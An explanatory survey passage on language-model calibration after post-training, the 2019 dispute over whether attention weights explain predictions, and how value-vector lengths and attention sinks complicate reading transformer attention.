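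*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised expected calibration error (ECE) in all four comparisons. For Gemma 2 2B, which was already instruction-tuned, ECE rose from 7.4% to 12.7% on a set of arithmetic problems and from 12.2% to 17.8% on GSM8K. For a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, it rose from 20.8% to 23.2% on the arithmetic problems and from 42.9% to 51.2% on GSM8K.

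*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting users' requests by purpose, without training examples. Five of the tuned models were less well calibrated than their base versions, but three were better calibrated. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, fell from 0.173 before tuning to 0.066 after. The study measures confidence only approximately, and Nakkiran and colleagues warn that results based on different notions of confidence are not directly comparable. But the exceptions are large enough to show that a model's calibration can't be inferred just from whether it has had post-training.

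### Repairs and their limits

The simplest way to correct poor calibration is to fit a temperature after training, but a temperature that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four post-trained models known for poor calibration. It compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which adds a calibration objective to further training, and with the paper's own new method, CALM.

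CALM fine-tunes the model while learning a separate scaling factor and offset for each token in the vocabulary. It chooses these to spread out the model's predictions on held-out inputs, while constraining the model to keep fitting its training data. The method therefore relies on these models usually being overconfident.

The table gives their ECEs on multiple-choice questions. "Matched" means the researchers fitted the temperature on the same kind of question, and "other" means they fitted or trained on general instructions.

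| Method | Llama-3.1 | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature, matched | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature, other | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| CFT, other | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| CALM, other | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

A single temperature works very well with matched data, but with other data it left Llama-3.1 and Vicuna worse calibrated than no correction did. CFT, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, did little better. CALM reduced the calibration error for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs.

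On free-text questions the gains were smaller. Jin and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, again measuring confidence as the share of sampled responses with the same meaning. The average error was 0.085 without repair, 0.067 with CALM and 0.111 with the best version of CFT. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, did much worse, with an average error of 0.646.

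Label smoothing worked much better for Huang and colleagues, who used it during instruction tuning and tested on multiple-choice questions. It reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with large vocabularies can't concentrate their probabilities as strongly, so they have less overconfidence for smoothing to prevent.

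*BaseCal* describes another method, DACA, which chooses a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to the base model's. DACA needs no labelled answers, but it requires both models to have the same top token. This rarely happens when they generate free-form text, so the method is mainly suited to multiple-choice questions.

In free text, temperature scaling can also change which answer is most probable, even though dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which next token is most probable. Suppose the first token is "Lyon" with a probability of 0.4, "Paris" with 0.3 or "It" with 0.3, and that "It" always leads to "It's Paris". At a temperature of 1, the answer Paris has a probability of 0.6. At 0.25, Lyon has about 0.61, because a low temperature favours the most probable single wording. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*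 proposes choosing the temperature to improve the calibration of answers directly, since temperature affects both the variety of the responses and the calibration of the tokens.

Van Niekerk and colleagues used the model's own confidence as a training signal. Their method generates ten solutions to each problem, each starting with a different first token. It ranks them by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the answer, and trains the model to prefer solutions with larger gaps. On a set of easy science questions, training with reinforcement learning cut Gemma 2's ECE from 16.1% to 5.1%, but training with direct preference optimization raised it to 18.8%. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning lowered the Qwen model's ECE only from 42.9% to 41.9%. The method never checks whether an answer is right, so it can help only where the model's more confident solutions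 are also more accurate.

### When string scores hide the better answer

String probabilities can also be so distorted that the model almost always chooses the same option. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". They added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option, including a closing tag, and took the option with the highest total as the prediction. In one test, the 9-billion-parameter model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems and scored 33.3%, the same as guessing.

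The repair adds a fixed offset to the score of each option. Only differences between scores matter, so three options require just two adjustable numbers. Yan and colleagues chose them without any correct answers, by making each option the prediction about a third of the time on a separate set of problems. One example for which the correct answer was "true" shows the effect:

| | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
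|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
| Offset added | none | 3.25 | 1.55 |
| After the repair | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

A softmax over the three original scores gives "unknown" a probability of about 0.86 and "true" 0.08. With the offsets, the probability of "true" rises to about 0.64. The same two offsets raised accuracy on all 1,000 problems to 60.2%, correcting 371 wrong predictions and making 102 correct ones wrong.

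The offsets contain no information about any particular problem, so the original scores must already have contained some evidence about which answers were right. Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures to express the answer. Their results don't fully support this, since about 40% of the predictions were still wrong after the repair. The method also requires knowing roughly how often each option is correct. They tested whether it improves accuracy, not calibration.

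Similar collapses occurred in Qwen3.5 base models, so the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found does not hold for every way of reading a base model's probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues let models answer freely after five examples, whereas Yan and colleagues scored fixed strings without examples. These scores can be misleading even when the model would answer sensibly in its own words.

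Some researchers also use "calibration" for a different property. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to produce random outputs in requested proportions. A model asked to simulate a fair coin should output "heads" half the time, but neither reply is correct or incorrect. The training typically cut the sampling error by a factor of two to four, but it made some models worse at arithmetic. This doesn't show that the models became better at predicting whether their factual answers were right.

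### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply is also generated text, so it may not match the probability the model gives the answer. In the Paris example, a model might add "I'm 95% sure" every time it answers Paris, although it gives that answer in only 80% of its responses. Researchers can test the calibration of these stated figures the same way they test the calibration of probabilities.

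Recent papers generally treat the confidence that models state as unreliable. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes it as frequently overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also calls it unreliable and instead trains the distribution of answers, rewarding responses for being correct and for agreeing with the model's other responses. Van Niekerk and colleagues, however, list asking a model for its confidence as an existing way to restore calibration after post-training. These papers base their judgements on earlier work rather than direct comparisons on the newest models. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training also calibrate stated confidence.

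Stated confidence is practical because the user needs only the model's text. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* notes that commercial services often do not expose logits. Without logits or token probabilities, a user can't compute the probability of a string or rescale it with a temperature. Researchers who need these numbers for every token can get them from models with public weights, such as the open models in these experiments.

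Repeated sampling also works from text alone, and it measures the model's behavior rather than its self-reports. However, 50 responses cost about 50 times as much as one, and the method needs a reliable way to decide which responses mean the same thing. The service's temperature setting also affects the result. A user who had the token probabilities for a single response would still need to sample. They could compute the probability of the string "Paris", which is 0.5, but they would need the other responses to find the answer's probability of 0.8.

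## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Three papers published in 2019 tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith found that removing the items with the most attention usually left the model's decision unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted part of this evidence but argued that Jain and Wallace had chosen their alternative weights too freely.

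Most of these experiments used text classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads words in order and carries information from each word to the next. The results therefore may not apply to transformers, which have many layers and heads.

### The models in the dispute

Jain and Wallace mainly studied the bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text both forwards and backwards. It produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, which can contain information about any other word in the text. The attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, using a softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors. For a two-class task, the prediction is

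$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability.

This setting is favorable for reading attention as an explanation because each text has only one set of weights, and only the output layer comes after it. The main complication is that $h_t$ contains information about more than word $t$. To see how much this matters, Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler averaging model, in which each vector depends only on its own word.

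Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, and recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They also tested question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words matter, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures. The first was a gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, which estimates how much the output would change if a word's embedding changed slightly. The second was leave-one-out, which deletes a word, reruns the model and records the change in output.

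They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The table shows the average correlations on five tasks and gives a range where the result differed between classes.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
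| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. At 0.08 they agree on 54%, hardly better than chance. Agreement is much higher in the averaging model, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network. Once the network has mixed information from different words, a large weight on the vector at "film" may reflect information from elsewhere in the text.

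The correlation may be low because most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking by importance is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but reply that noise should also affect the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out. Those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except in natural language inference. Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might still identify the few most important words correctly.

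Wiegreffe and Pinter found this experiment convincing, but later work challenged it. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that compared attention with several established explanation methods, including integrated gradients. Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that agreement should not be used to judge an explanation.

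The correlation test has a serious difficulty, because low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth. Still, their results are hard to dismiss entirely. Leave-one-out directly measures how the output changes when a word is removed, and people who read an attention heat map, which shades words by weight, usually expect the darkest words to make the most difference.

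### Shuffled weights and the need for attention

Jain and Wallace then kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed, randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. If the original weights explained the prediction, moving them to other words should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports that shuffling a model's attention weights often hardly changed its output, even when one word originally had a very large weight. One example is a negative film review that calls the film "a waste of time". The model gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive and put much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of just 0.006, so the large weight on "waste" does not show that this word decided the prediction.

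The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction falls if the model gives them too little weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether the models needed attention. They trained the same kind of LSTM classifier with every word's attention weight fixed to the same value. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds.

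| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Attention makes almost no difference on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the news and newsgroup datasets are not useful for settling the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both from their later experiments but kept SST as a borderline case, although attention made only 0.001 more difference there than on 20 Newsgroups.

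This weakens the shuffling result as a general argument against attention. It also makes the correlation of 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups weaker evidence, because the model could do almost as well on that task without learned weights. But someone reading a heat map for such a task still can't tell from it that the attention weights are unimportant.

### Searching for alternative weights

In the most disputed test, Jain and Wallace took each text and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when the two sets give weight to entirely different words.

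In many cases, Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that differed from the original weights by close to the maximum possible amount. For the negative film review, the alternative weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", but the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. The Diabetes dataset was again an exception, because it was hard to find very different weights that kept a positive prediction.

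The reason alternatives exist is simple arithmetic. The output layer multiplies the weighted sum of vectors by $\theta$, which is the same as first giving each word a score $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ and then averaging the scores:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

Suppose that a text has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a logit of

$$0 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

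and weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$$

One heat map highlights only the middle word, and the other highlights everything except the middle word. The two sets of weights are as different as possible, but the prediction is exactly the same.

In longer texts, more of the attention weights can vary without changing the prediction. The weights must add up to one, and the weighted average they produce must equal the original logit. With three words, these two conditions leave one weight free to vary, but with 179 tokens, the average length of the IMDB reviews, they usually leave 177. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar point when they say it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights they were looking for.

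The size of the permitted change also affects how easy the search is. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6, and a probability of 0.02 to about −3.9. For a review like the one about the waste of time, any weights that give a logit below −3.9 therefore count as leaving the prediction unchanged. The search becomes easier as the model becomes more certain.

The same arithmetic explains the exceptions. If one word has a score of 5 and all the others have 0, a logit of 4 requires a weight of 0.8 on that word, however the remaining weight is divided. A few telltale words in a hospital note could have similarly dominant scores. If the scores are instead 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the logit must stay between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the weights are, so shuffling the weights will change it very little. Recurrent networks seem to tend towards this second case. Bastings and Filippova cite Mohankumar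 and colleagues, who found that the vectors an LSTM produces for different words are very similar.

### Whether a model would produce the alternatives

Jain and Wallace inserted the alternative weights by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this breaks the link between the attention weights and the rest of the model. The attention layer was trained together with the layers around it, and for this review it will always give "waste" its original weight. The hand-picked weights may be ones that no trained model would compute. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternatives might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer. They also chose new weights for each text separately, so they didn't need one rule that worked for all of them.

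Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a large difference between two sets of attention weights means little unless we know how much the weights normally vary. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on the diabetes notes, the weights for patients without diabetes varied a lot between training runs. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

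Variation between training runs can also be a reason to doubt attention as an explanation. Suppose two runs produce models that make the same prediction for a patient, but their attention heat maps highlight different words in the note. Each heat map might describe its own model correctly, but neither would be a reliable guide to which words indicate the diagnosis.

The fairest version of the search, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, is to train a complete second model. They trained one to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, by minimizing

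$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

over all the training texts. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The second model has to compute its weights from the text in the normal way, so it can't use a different trick for each review.

The table shows their best-performing second models among those whose attention differed from the original's by an average of more than 0.4 on the same scale of 0 to about 0.69.

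| Task | F1, original model | F1, second model | Average change in prediction | Difference in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These models are about as accurate as the originals and make almost the same predictions, but their attention is substantially different. On IMDB, Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the difference in attention to 0.615 while keeping an F1 of 0.905. On the diabetes notes, raising it to 0.646 lowered the F1 to 0.690, so that model did depend on its attention weights.

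Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they argue that the original search greatly exaggerated how easy. Their example is a positive review that praises the "brilliant and moving performances" of two actors. The hand-picked alternative puts all the weight on one word, whereas the trained one still spreads it over several.

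Another of their results favors attention. When they set $\lambda$ to zero, so that the second model only had to copy the predictions, its attention differed from the original's by only 0.04 to 0.10. The original weights are therefore not arbitrary, since ordinary training tends to produce similar ones, although it is possible to train a model that predicts equally well with different weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that people can even train attention to misrepresent what a model uses.

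### Reusing the weights in a simpler model

If the alternative weights are as good as the originals, they should be equally useful in another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simpler network that processes each word without seeing the words around it. They gave it fixed attention weights from different sources and trained the rest of the network. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
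|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second LSTM, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped on every task and worked better than weights the simple network learned for itself. On diabetes, SST and IMDB, the second LSTM's weights did much worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that normal attention learns something meaningful about which words go with which labels, and that the alternatives lack it.

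The anaemia result does not fit this pattern. Weights from the second LSTM gave an F1 of 0.932, slightly above the original's 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that this happened because most of the anaemia examples are positive and a few words tend to indicate the answer. They also note that the second model's attention differed less from the original's on this task (about 0.58) than on the others (more than 0.61). But 0.58 is still over four fifths of the maximum, so two very different sets of weights were equally useful on this task.

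The other three tasks show that the original weights are informative, but this is weaker than showing that they are faithful. The LSTM computed the weights after reading the whole text, so they can pass on information about context that the simple network can't get by itself. For example, a low weight on "good" might reflect a "not" just before it. The weights would then improve the simple network's predictions without showing how much the LSTM relied on "good".

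The second LSTM also complicates the argument, because it predicts well even though its weights are poor guides for the simple network. A model can therefore be accurate while its attention highlights words that are not much use by themselves. Its accuracy and heat maps alone would not show this, so a further test is needed, such as the one with the simple network.

### Removing the most attended items

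Serrano and Smith set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words in the text. This avoids the problem that a recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

Serrano and Smith's classifiers had five or ten classes and sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Some applied attention first to words and then to sentences, while others applied it directly to all the words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model changed its decision.

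When the researchers removed one item at a time, removing the item with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the models that read sentences with recurrent networks before attending to them, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. This surprised the researchers, because these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One reason may be that several sentences contain the same evidence. For example, a question about sport might mention sport in three places, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

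They therefore kept removing items, starting with the most attended, until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the items that drive the decision near the top, so that removing a few is enough to change it. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the probability of the model's choice responds to each attention weight.

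Ranking items by attention often worked better than a random order but worse than ranking them by gradients. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient ranking did better on more than half of the texts. In many cases, neither ranking gave a short explanation, because the researchers had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed.

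Decisions changed sooner in models whose vectors mixed only neighboring words, and much sooner in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention was about as good as the gradients, or better. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their averaging model.

Serrano and Smith also changed weights by hand, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the model never learned to work with such weights partly applies to their test. Rescaling only reduces this problem. However, comparing rankings is fairer than testing attention alone, since both rankings go through the same procedure. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a more moderate claim than "attention is not explanation".

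### An explanation and the only explanation

Much of the dispute depends on what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace expect different explanations to go with different predictions, so they count alternative weights that produce the same prediction as evidence against the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

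They are clearly right in one kind of case. Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "boring", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. An explanation that mentions only "waste" is incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace allow for this possibility, though they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, if the model's own weights are 0, 1 and 0, the output comes entirely from the vector at the middle word. This is true even though the model could have attended to the other two words instead and reached the same prediction. The weights correctly show which vectors the model combined, but not whether the prediction depended on that choice.

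A reader can therefore learn something from the weights about what the model did at this step, but needs another test to find out what would have changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. If an explanation only needs to be convincing, several can be acceptable, and researchers should test them with people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights are relevant. They say their own results should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a model's prediction.

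In a later joint talk, Jain replied to their criticism by accepting that a prediction can have several valid causes, then asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. None of the experiments with alternative weights can answer this question, because they show only that other weights would have worked.

### How much depends on the task and the model

Later studies looked for conditions in which attention is more informative. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that in tasks where a model reads a single text, such as judging a film review, attention acts more like a gate that controls how much of each vector passes through, and doesn't explain the prediction. In tasks with two texts, such as translation or inference, changing the weights seriously harmed performance, and attention agreed better with other measures of importance.

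Jain and Wallace's own figures support only part of this. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that it was considerably harder to shuffle attention without changing the output when the model answered questions about CNN articles, a task that involves both a question and an article. Yet on the same task, attention's correlation with the gradient was only 0.20. A model's output may therefore depend on its attention weights even if they rank the words poorly.

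The type of attention may also matter. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked whether the vectors with the most attention also contain the most information about the model's output. They grouped the vectors from a whole test set by attention rank, with the most attended vector from each text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. They then ranked the groups by how much information each contained about the output, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight.

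For LSTMs with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, the average correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the models, additive attention averaged 0.80, but scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers, averaged only 0.45. Attention was also less reliable when its weights were close together, so a small difference in shading on a heat map may mean nothing.

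Wen and colleagues repeated the test on second models trained using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlations fell by no more than 0.09. They see this as a sign that attention is robust. If they are right, two models can give nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, and each can still attend to the vectors most informative in its own computation.

This is the best evidence for attention from these experiments, but the correlation describes averages over a test set, so it doesn't show that the heat map for a particular review is right. It also concerns the vectors that enter the attention layer, and Wen and colleagues say that more work is needed to connect attention to the words in the input.

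Other researchers have tried to strengthen the connection between attention weights and a model's decisions. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to produce more varied vectors for different words, and found that removing highly attended items then changed the decision more easily. Bibal and colleagues report that this training also made the explanations more plausible. These results show that attention can become more informative if developers design for it, but they don't justify trusting the attention of a model trained only for accuracy.

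### Whether to use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova regard much of the dispute as unnecessary and prefer methods designed to measure which input words mattered. They find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them as the explanation. They also cite a study in which the methods they prefer matched words to their translations better than attention did even in machine translation, where researchers first used attention to inspect a model.

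They assume that the reader is a developer who wants a faithful account of the model. They accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, and cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster when shown attention trained on human explanations.

Bibal and colleagues give two reasons to keep studying attention as an explanation. A model has to learn its attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they also explained its predictions. The dispute has also led researchers to develop models whose attention is more faithful. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention for explaining an existing model, especially as gradients also take little compute. The second reason is stronger, but it applies mainly to people building a new model.

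According to the survey by Bibal and colleagues, the dispute has been hard to settle because researchers often tested only one or two tasks, used different types of network, and did not share a definition of explanation. Many also judged attention against gradients or similar methods, which can themselves be misleading. Bibal and colleagues conclude that how to evaluate faithfulness is still an open question.

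Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, gave a joint talk in 2023, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* They agreed that both of their search procedures had found alternative weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer". They also warned that it is tempting to read too much into attention because it is easy to compute and produces satisfying pictures.

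By then they had worked together on a different approach, using the transformer BERT. Their system first selects the words whose attention is above a threshold as the explanation, then classifies the text. The aim is to build faithfulness into the model instead of checking for it afterwards.

Jain and Wiegreffe described the classifiers in the original dispute as having a "single layer, single query, single head". A transformer has many layers and heads, so it has no single obvious heat map to argue over. Jain and Wiegreffe considered attention no longer very useful for explaining individual answers on the tasks researchers now study, but still important for understanding how transformers work.

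## What attention weights leave out in a transformer

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute produced one set of attention weights for each text. BERT-base, a widely studied transformer, produces 144, because it has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Even together, these sets give only the proportions in which the heads mix vectors. They don't show how long those vectors are, which words they carry information about, or what the rest of the network does with them.

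### The length and direction of a contribution

For each position $j$, a head adds the vector $a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$ to position $i$. This vector is the attention weight times the transformed value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring its length instead of $a_{ij}$ alone.

Suppose an attention head gives one word a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, respectively. The first word then contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second contributes one of length 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. A heat map of the weights would shade the first word four times as strongly, although the second contributes over twelve times as much.

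Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around its average, so the correction is modest for many words. It is much larger for punctuation and for the separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph. These tokens get large attention weights, but their contributions are generally small. For separators, vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

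BERT also tends to discount common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors, which attention heat maps don't show. A word's rarity in the training data had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. When special tokens, periods and commas were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to match words with their translations. In the best layer, the error rate against human word alignments was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two conventional alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. This is good evidence that vector length adds useful information. However, matching human alignments shows only that the scores are plausible, and the model may still have relied on other words.

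Measuring length also leaves out direction. Suppose that three words contribute the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.2). The first two are five times as long as the third, but they cancel, so the head's output is exactly the third word's contribution. Removing either long vector alone would still change the output a lot. Contributions from different heads can cancel too. Kobayashi and colleagues allow for this by adding up each word's contributions across all the heads in a layer before measuring the length, but this doesn't deal with cancellation between words.

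### Attention sinks

The weights in a softmax head must add up to one, even when no position contains anything the head normally collects. The head can still keep its output small by placing most of its weight on a position with a very short value vector. If that vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 5, a weight of 0.95 on the short one limits the output's length to about 0.35. Without such a position, the output could be as long as 5.

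In most language models, this position is the first one, which every later position can attend to. It often holds a marker for the beginning of the text. An attention sink is a position that draws a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest. In a sentence without apostrophes, the attention heat map therefore shows intense focus on the marker even though the head does almost nothing.

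Barbero and colleagues also used 170 prompts to count the heads with strong sinks in the Llama 3.1 models, meaning heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model, which has 16,128 heads.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks, tokens such as the first one that draw a large share of attention, are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and too much blending would make them all alike. The paper tests this in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors at other positions change. The effect spreads much further without the beginning-of-sequence token.

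This test is weak because removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always began with a marker. When they removed it, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, but the average loss on held-out text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models no longer predicted text well. Their comparison of small models trained on texts of different lengths is a better test. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and much more common in those trained on longer texts, as the theory predicts.

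*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 model produces a sink. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. Each attention score therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key, which shifts a key's score by the same amount for every query. This shift is very large for the first position. Adding 5 to a score, for example, multiplies its exponential in the softmax by about 148.

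The increase comes from the vector that GPT-2 adds to the first token to encode its position. The first feed-forward network turns this vector into one with a few extremely large numbers, and the key matrices pass those numbers on in a direction that matches the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing it and measuring the average attention weight on the first position:

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first position |
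|---|---|
| No change | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Set the three relevant key-matrix columns to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 |

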